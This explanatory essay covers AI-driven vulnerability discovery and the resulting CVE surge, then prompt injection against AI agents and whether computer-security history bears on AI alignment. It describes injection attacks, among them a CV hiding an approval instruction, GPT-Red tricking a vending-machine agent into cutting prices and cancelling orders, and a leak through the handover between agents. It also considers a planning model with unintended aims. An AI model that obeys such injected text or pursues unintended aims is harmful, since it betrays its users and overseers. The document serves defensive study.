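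A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is stronger evidence that earlier searches had missed whole groups of flaws. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no piece here." A frame with 65,536 pieces contains a real piece with that number, which causes the decoder to write outside its memory. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the error, because ordinary videos have only a few pieces per frame. Running the same tools for longer would probably not have helped much.

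### The 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that version 150 fixed 271 more, found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) notes that people had been arguing about whether Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities, and that this result gave them some data.

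Shi and colleagues counted 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine years, or about 181 a year. The 271 flaws were about a year and a half's worth at that rate. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

One strong model searched Firefox's code, and developers fixed the flaws it found. Within months, a stronger model found twelve times as many. Some of the difference may have come from more computing time or from the software Mozilla built to run the model and check its findings. Even so, it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first search that Firefox had few flaws left.

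### How many vulnerabilities people reported

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security-data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast 66,000 for the year, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. In late September The Record, a security news site, reported a new projection of 96,000, which the count passed about six weeks later.

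The rise was steepest at Microsoft. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that Microsoft's monthly releases averaged about 100 advisories before June. The September release had 975 and the October release had 1,415. Linux reached nearly 2,000 CVEs per release, although its developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

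Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI accounts for most of the increase. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could directly credit Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by November 9, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Many other people were using AI tools, so the surge doesn't depend on one model.

CVE counts also leave out much of what AI has found. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, more than all the CVEs published in 2026 up to mid-November. Partners can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them, and one CVE can cover many flaws. Mozilla explicitly credited only three CVEs to Mythos Preview for Firefox 150.

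### Exploited flaws rose much less

If attackers had exploited these flaws as fast as people reported them, the number of exploited flaws should have doubled too. Most counts show a smaller rise. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counts additions to the KEV catalog up to November 27. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives Google's own figures, and *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages.

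| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 by November 14 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft advisories per month | About 100 before June | 1,415 in October | 14 |
| KEV additions | 224 a year earlier | 324 by November 27 | 1.4 |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 to August | 1.7 |
| Exploited zero-days per month (Google) | 8 in 2025 | 11 to August | 1.4 |

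Talos made the same comparison at the end of September, when CVEs were up 105 percent from a year earlier and KEV additions were up 37 percent. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, adds that KEV additions had already grown 30 percent the year before. Another 30 percent increase would have raised the 224 additions to about 291. The actual figure was 324, only about 33 above that trend.

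Talos also found that attackers had exploited just three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. Those counts date from soon after the releases, so they will probably rise.

VulnCheck keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws, and its figures are less reassuring. Cornelißen reports that the list had 1,363 entries for 2026 and that the exploited share of CVEs had stayed at about 1.4 percent. Since the total number of CVEs had doubled, the number of exploited flaws had doubled too. The US catalog's slower growth may therefore reflect how CISA, the agency that runs it, chooses entries, as well as what attackers do.

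Google's analysis helps explain the increase. Without zero-days, the monthly totals include only flaws that attackers exploited after they were public, and these rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to read patches and turn them into exploits, which is easier than finding new flaws.

Zero-days rose less, and much of their increase came in August, when there were 22. The other seven months averaged about nine, only slightly above the 2025 average. But at the eight-month average of about 11 a month, the year would end with about 130, well above Google's yearly totals since 2021, which had stayed between 60 and 100.

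Some attackers use AI to find new flaws. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google discovered an exploit that attackers had built with AI. Google's chief analyst thought there were probably many more that nobody had traced.

### When defenders find a flaw for attackers

An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets support staff control computers from elsewhere. After the flaw became public in February, one group of attackers exploited it within four days, and five more did so within a week. Rescorla argues against reporting flaws partly because of the harm from attacks that follow disclosure, but AI has probably also made it more likely that an attacker would have found this flaw anyway.

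Most flaws that AI finds don't end this way. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 credited to Anthropic, whereas a rate of 1.4 percent would predict about six. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but many of the 442 were still new, and a flaw that developers fix before anyone exploits it is a success for defenders. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, reported in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, found that AI-discovered flaws were as likely to be exploited as others in the first half of 2026.

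In Google's data, the flaws probably found by AI tended to be more serious than the rest. Half of them let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google rated 58 percent of them medium risk and 39 percent low, compared with 28 and 69 percent of the others. About 3 percent of each group received a higher rating. Google thinks AI's findings skewed toward medium risk largely because researchers point AI at important systems, and says that public records don't identify all the flaws AI has found.

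### What the KEV catalog leaves out

CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only when it has evidence of an attack. Someone has to notice a break-in, work out which flaw the attacker used and report it. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, points out that flaws disclosed in the fall may therefore join the list later. The growth figure rose from Talos's 37 percent at the end of September to KBY's 45 percent two months later. Either delayed entries or a real increase in attacks could explain this rise.

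Like Google's zero-day totals, the catalog counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw behind an outbreak the size of WannaCry counts the same as one used against a single company. Attackers need only enough working exploits to reach their targets, and they can reuse each one many times. If a group already has all the exploits it needs, another thousand AI-found flaws won't make it attack more often.

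For the same reason, slow growth in the catalog doesn't show that fixing the new flaws was pointless, because developers may have fixed some that attackers would have used next year. Rosendahl found that a third of the year's KEV entries were flaws first published in 2025 or earlier, so late patching was still a large part of the problem.

### The case that the wave will pass

Talos expects the number of vulnerabilities found by AI to peak and then decline, because AI models are working through a finite backlog of old code. Once developers have fixed the flaws in it, they can use AI to check new code before release. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run for the same reason, after a difficult transition. deSouza (2026), writing for Google, makes a similar prediction in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster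 Than Ever*. All three predictions come from companies that sell AI or security products, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Hinton reports the historical comparison that Talos uses, which is with format-string flaws. In C, a programmer can print a user's name in two ways:

```c
printf(name);         // treats the name as formatting instructions
printf("%s", name);   // prints the name as ordinary text
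```

The first line works for ordinary names. But some formatting codes make the program print values from its memory, and one makes it write to memory. An attacker who enters those codes as a name can take over the program. People recognized this as a new kind of flaw in 2000. The number found each year rose until 2005 and then declined.

This example shows that a large backlog can shrink, but format-string flaws were unusually easy to find, fix and prevent. A tool can spot the mistake by checking one argument, the correction takes a few characters, and compilers can warn programmers who repeat it. AI is finding many kinds of flaws at once, though Talos says none of the kinds are new. Memory corruption as a whole is a closer comparison, and programmers were still writing C code with memory-corruption bugs decades after they understood the problem. Even if AI discoveries followed the format-string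 curve, five years of growth from April 2026 would put the peak in 2031.

Some evidence from Linux suggests that repair can catch up. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, has said that fixes now outpace new reports in one part of the kernel. If that continues, the number of known but unfixed flaws there will fall. But this doesn't show that few undiscovered flaws remain, because developers could also get ahead by writing fixes faster. That part of the kernel may also not be typical of the rest.

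### The case that far more flaws remain

The Firefox searches are the best evidence for the opposite view. After twenty years of paid and unpaid work, Firefox still had at least 293 flaws that two AI models could find within a few months. Nobody knows how many a third model would find. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November model is better at discovering vulnerabilities than its predecessors.

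Anderson's model of testing gives a reason to expect more. In that model, the rate of discovery after *t* hours of testing is *k*/*t*. Adding up the discoveries between *t* hours and 10*t* hours gives

*k* × ln 10 ≈ 2.3*k*,

which is the same however large *t* is. Each tenfold increase in total testing therefore exposes another batch of flaws as large as the last one. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper every year or two, the batches could keep coming for a long time. The model can't hold forever, since a program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows where it would stop.

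The CVE counts hadn't leveled off by November. Google recorded similar numbers of disclosures in July (10,477) and August (10,740), but the pace then increased. Talos's total had only recently passed 70,000 at the end of September, and CVE.ICU's was 97,664 six weeks later. Even allowing for differences between the two counts, that is at least 15,000 a month.

Programmers are also still adding flaws. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, writes that even experienced developers can't write secure code in languages such as C. If he is right, new flaws will keep adding to the backlog until developers change languages or let AI check everything they write.

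### Repair as the new limit

When searching for flaws was slow, developers could usually fix them about as fast as people reported them. With AI, many projects now receive reports faster than their developers can fix the flaws. By November 2, Anthropic's public record of its open-source work listed 37,966 possible flaws. VulnCheck used the 217 marked "fixed" to argue that the project was failing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked that count against Anthropic's own summary and found a fairer figure of 629, which includes fixes by developers who never replied to Anthropic.

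Developers had fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 possible flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects. Anthropic had not reported nearly 33,000 others, though some of those were duplicates or mistakes. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had time to report. A long list of unfixed flaws is also valuable to anyone who steals it.

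In October, Anthropic began letting projects opt in to reports that no person had checked, and it sent nearly 5,000 of them. This removes one bottleneck by moving the work of checking reports to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Later that month, curl began taking reports of minor flaws in public because its team couldn't keep up.

AI severity ratings don't always help maintainers decide what to fix first. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. A later analysis cited by VulnCheck found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers know better which parts of a program an attacker can reach, but they also have more reason than a contractor to play down a flaw they would have to fix.

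Companies that install the patches have a similar problem. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that they should prioritize flaws by exploitation, exposure and business impact. A CISA directive in June took this approach for US federal agencies. How quickly an agency must fix a flaw depends on whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

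Such deadlines leave little time to test patches. Some people linked outages in November 2026 to patching. If they were right, defenders' patching caused part of the harm from the surge, and that part won't appear in any count of attacks.

The strain may also change how people disclose flaws. Researchers have traditionally given companies about 90 days to write a patch before going public. Talos reports that some now publish immediately, reasoning that if one AI can find a flaw, others can too. That is a good argument for a shorter wait when a company can patch quickly, but a shorter wait mostly helps attackers when a project has three volunteers and hundreds of reports to handle.

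### What data would decide

A simple example shows why the 2026 counts can't settle the argument. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that existing methods could find, programmers add 100 a year, and searchers find 10 percent a year. Discoveries stay at 100 a year. Then AI lets searchers find half of the visible flaws each year. The table compares a world where the tools stay at that level with one where each year's model also exposes 400 old flaws that earlier tools couldn't see:

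| Flaws found | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools stop improving | 100 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 125 |
| Each model exposes 400 more | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Both views predict the same jump in the first year. Their predictions differ only from the second year on, and only if people keep searching equally hard.

Mozilla or OpenBSD could get an answer sooner by repeating a search under fixed conditions. For example, someone could spend another $20,000 running Mythos Preview on the 2026 version of OpenBSD after developers had fixed the flaws it found earlier. If it found almost nothing new, few flaws that it could detect would remain. Running a newer model on the same code with the same budget would then show how many flaws Mythos Preview had missed. Ozment and Schechter could not control search effort in this way.

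Overlap between searches would help too. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* flaws appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

If two searches find 200 and 150 flaws, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 1,000. With 100 in common, the estimate is only 300, so most of the flaws would already be known. Duplicates in Anthropic's record jumped from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Some of the jump may come from older duplicates being recorded late, in a batch. AI models also tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too high and the estimate too low. Comparing AI discoveries with those of people using other methods would give a better estimate.

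None of this would measure harm, which would require investigators to count break-ins and losses and to record which flaw let the attacker in and whether a patch was available at the time. Insurers and companies that investigate break-ins already hold some of these records. If losses from unpatched old flaws grew while losses from zero-days fell, the surge would have helped the people who install updates quickly at the expense of those who don't.

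## Prompt injection, where AI systems face patching and redesign

The AI agents that find flaws in other software have a serious vulnerability to prompt injection. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys an instruction in text that it should treat only as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for an interview, and the model does.

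In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. In an indirect one, the attacker never uses the system and instead plants the instruction in text that the system will read. Developers have tried to patch the problem by training models to resist such instructions and by filtering what the models read. They have also redesigned the system around the model to limit what an injected instruction can do.

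### SQL injection and parameterized queries

The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to most databases. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by pasting the name a customer types into a ready-made query:

```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Ada'
```

An attacker types `Ada' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark after "Ada" ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query:

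```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Ada' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every account and the database returns every balance.

The developer could patch this query by neutralizing quotation marks before pasting the name in. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from an organization that publishes advice on software security, strongly discourages relying on that, because the details differ between databases and it can miss cases. A parameterized query avoids the problem by leaving a gap for the name:

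```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?
```

The program defines the whole query first and passes the name separately, so nothing the attacker types as the name can become a command. The database searches for a customer whose name is literally `Ada' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

Parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection only if developers use them throughout, since an attacker needs just one query that still pastes in text. Some parts of a query, such as table names and the sort order, can't be parameters, so OWASP advises choosing those from a fixed list. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, while OWASP still calls such flaws very common. David C also writes that safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

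### Why language models have no such separation

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that language models have no counterpart to the parameterized query. A database handles commands and stored names differently, but a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training can make the model likely to treat the labeled CV as data, but can't guarantee it.

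He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that constrains what the system can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

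The argument is convincing about how current models work. It doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a real boundary, and David C claims only that there is a good chance the problem will last. It also doesn't show how often a well-trained model fails, and developers have reduced that failure rate a lot.

### Training, filters and repeated red-teaming

A filter scans incoming text for instructions before the model acts on it. Testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the specific defense. The big developers therefore also train the model itself on attacks that human red teams or other AI models have found.

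OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when a defender obeyed an injected instruction, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. When tested on scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older model GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

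OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026. One kind of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time worked on GPT-5.6 less than 10 percent of the time. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also found no loss in the model's general abilities, which is the main attraction of this approach.

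The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and VentureBeat later compared newer models from both companies:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a browser | 5.9% |
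| Claude Opus 4.8 | Using a browser | About 31%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connected apps | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |

These tests differ too much to rank the models by. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 5.9 percent on one test but 0.1 percent on a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, where Opus 4.6 scored about 18 percent, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Anthropic reported that its later Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

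But progress has not been steady. GPT-5.5's failure rate was 3.7 percent, up from 0.2 percent for its predecessor on the same test, and Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks while coding. Yet OpenAI reports that each release resisted GPT-Red better than the last, so the trend depends on which attacks the tester uses.

The 0.05 percent is probably also optimistic, because OpenAI measured it with the attacker it had used in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, as most indirect injections would. Even at 0.05 percent, someone who emails an injection to 10,000 agents would succeed about five times, and sending email costs almost nothing.

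The two figures for Opus 4.6 also show how much persistence helps an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 percent. It took 200, so some scenarios must have been easy to break and others much harder. This resembles Anderson's picture of software flaws, in which each further gain takes much more searching. Training has made these models harder to attack, but there is no sign that it has eliminated all the attacks that work.

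### Six design patterns

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that manages a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI could train the agent's model to resist GPT-Red's messages. It could also reconsider whether an agent that reads customers' messages should be able to change prices.

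David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer, and Baibhav Bista. Customers can't set prices, so under this rule the agent couldn't set them while handling customers' messages.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents along these lines:

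| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
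| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Alter what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Alter the data passing through the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

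The stricter patterns give up more flexibility. A customer service agent with a fixed list of actions can't help with a request its developers didn't foresee. A looser plan may not protect much. For example, if an assistant commits to using only two harmless-looking commands, for finding and moving files, an injection could still get it to move private files to a public folder.

Asking the user to approve each action offers limited protection, because tired people approve actions without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent built on current models can be both fully general and reliably safe, so they ask developers to give up some generality.

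### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It combines the dual-model design, which Willison had proposed in 2023, with labels that track where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. Suppose a user asks it to send Bob the sales report, using the address in his latest message:

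1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program:

```python
report = find_file("sales report")
message = latest_message(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("What email address is given here?", message)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model never sees the report or the message.
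3. At the third line, a second model reads Bob's message and returns an address. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values carries their labels along.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids sending the report to that address, the email doesn't go out.

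If Bob's message contains an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it can't delete anything, and the program has no line that does. The program works much like a parameterized query, because its structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives and the text can only supply values.

CaMeL also needs the labels because an attacker can still change what fills the gap, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example in which a quarantined model reads both private notes and an attacker's email. Without labels, the model can copy the notes into its reply, which the plan then sends. Adding labels makes the interpreter block that reply no matter what the quarantined model does. Each of these results covers one particular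 plan.

CaMeL is therefore designed to guarantee two things. The first is that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, which is a version of the control-flow integrity that engineers developed for C programs. The second is that every action has to pass the security policy. This protection is only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write for each set of tools.

### Test results and lost usefulness

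In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that several agents shared each task, and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. They had switched off the security policies, so the experiment tested only the fixed plan.

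CaMeL's benefit depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, successful attacks fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. With Fable 5 they fell from 1.5 percent to zero, and with GPT-5.5 there were none even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show immunity, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. In OpenAI's own test, 3.7 percent of attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, which supports their warning. Researchers can no longer use a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks to distinguish a model that resists well from a design that makes an attack impossible.

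CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model has to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a search result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent adds it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In some runs, one agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used.

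A request like "do what my accountant's email asks" is even harder, because the actions are in the untrusted text. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

### Attacks that a fixed plan doesn't stop

The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planning model treated that request as coming from its user, so it added the extra email to its plan. The data leaked even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

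Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of such agents if one of them uses an untrusted source. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. None of the 4,745 attacks they tried against it succeeded, and it reduced usefulness only a little further. The flaw was at the edge of what the guarantee covered, as in the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

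CaMeL's interpreter can also miss some dependencies. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the answer stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it depends on the email. This is an ordinary bug that developers can patch.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that writes a program covering everything the screen might show. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unrestricted ones.

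The redesign prevents an attacker from adding a branch to such a program, but the attacker can still influence which branch it takes. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that a routine step for closing notices clicks on the ad. A security policy is little help because the same click may close a window or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried to mitigate such attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but they expect any such defense to be probabilistic.

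### Stricter and looser successors

Nikolaou and colleagues made CaMeL stricter by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. A company might require a person's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Their system translates the plan into a simplified representation of every path it could take and searches for one that skips the approval. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planning model, which tries again. The simplification can cause the system to reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's use of Python makes such checks harder, because the language leaves many things undecided until a program runs.

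*Twin Agent* (2026) instead uses two agents. One explores the untrusted material and may send only short hints to the other, which acts. This kept much of the usefulness that a fixed plan loses and greatly reduced successful attacks in tests. But a short hint can still carry an instruction, and the design has no formal guarantee, so it mitigates prompt injection rather than eliminating the whole class of attack.

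The results for all these systems come from benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about whether companies will accept a slower and less flexible agent. Vendors of C software rejected strong protections over much smaller drawbacks.

### The same model inside a safer system

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hope for systems that stay secure even though the language model inside them remains vulnerable. CaMeL shows that this is possible for one kind of harm. Its quarantined model is still as easy to fool, but the surrounding software limits what the model's output can affect. Rust similarly blocks most memory corruption without making programmers more careful.

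The guarantee therefore covers what outsiders can get an agent to do through the text it reads. It doesn't cover the user's own request, so if a user pastes an attacker's text into that request, the planning model receives it as a trusted instruction. CaMeL also trusts the planning model. If that model wrote a harmful plan with no attacker involved, the interpreter would carry out every step the security policy allowed.

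## Whether the security record carries over to AI alignment

CaMeL's trust in its own planning model is a problem if that model has aims its makers didn't intend, which is the main worry of many people who work on AI alignment. Some of them think the history of computer security shows that developers can't make such a model safe by fixing its misbehavior piece by piece. Their argument has three premises:

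1. Patching has never made a complex system safe from a capable opponent who keeps adapting.
2. A capable AI with the wrong aims would be such an opponent.
3. People could not repair some of its failures afterward.

If all three premises are true, developers need a sound design before they build the first dangerous system. The earlier cases mostly support the premise about patching, although a fully updated phone now keeps out nearly everyone except specialists. The other two premises are about AI, so security history alone can't establish them.

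### Yudkowsky's dialogues

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known version of the argument, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). It is a fictional dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who doubts that security is a special problem.

Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input, so that there are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and to suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Someone who tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Coral adds that any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, hostile or not, can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI would contain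 such processes.

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, instead of whether it works in the expected cases. Yudkowsky thinks many programmers have only the easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia. They imagine attacks and block them one by one. For example, a programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A deeper solution stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

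Amber thinks a separately hidden key makes the file safer, so Coral asks whether seven keys in different places would make it practically unbreakable. The extra keys would add little, because adding weak defenses multiplies the protection only if they fail independently. If an attacker has an independent one in ten chance of finding each key, the attacker finds all seven one time in ten million. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk, the overall risk is at least 5 percent however many keys there are.

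Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he replied that nobody's safety should depend on that guess. He argued that the system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. More generally, he objects to any AI that searches for ways to hurt people and fails only because its developers have blocked the routes they thought of. He wants developers to build an AI that never runs such a search.

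That is a sensible goal, but the dialogue doesn't explain how to reach it. Programmers who wanted to stop storing passwords could use hash functions. AI developers have no comparable way to guarantee that a trained model never runs a harmful search, so for now they must rely on the kind of defenses Yudkowsky calls shallow.

In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods and plans to think about security after it has a working prototype. Coral replies that nobody can add security at the end. OpenBSD can do less than a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, can, because OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code carefully enough. Coral expects a careful project in new territory to take at least 50 percent or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less.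 Good advice won't save a hopeless project. If the odds against it are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times likelier still leaves them at 200,000 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and the dialogues contain little evidence a reader could check. Some evidence now counts against Coral's claim that no method will ever make insecure software slower to write than secure software. On Google's Android team, Rust changes needed fewer revisions and less review time than C++ changes of similar size. Rust rules out only one kind of flaw, and Coral could answer that careless Rust is faster still. But the Android figures suggest that safety sometimes takes less time than Coral expects.

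Coral also concedes that fixing bugs as they show up is the right choice for software that is offline, has too few users for one of them to turn hostile, doesn't handle money or hold valuable data, and can't injure anyone. So even Yudkowsky's case against patching depends on how much harm a failure could do. Most AI agents in 2026 don't meet these conditions.

### Elspood's lessons from web security

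*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) describes a client whose website had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker type a script into a form and have it run in other visitors' browsers. Elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, reported the flaw every year. Each time, the client added a filter for the latest attack, and the next year elspood got past it. The client could have fixed the flaw by encoding its output so that browsers display whatever users type as plain text. Like a parameterized query, this would have worked against attacks nobody had thought of yet.

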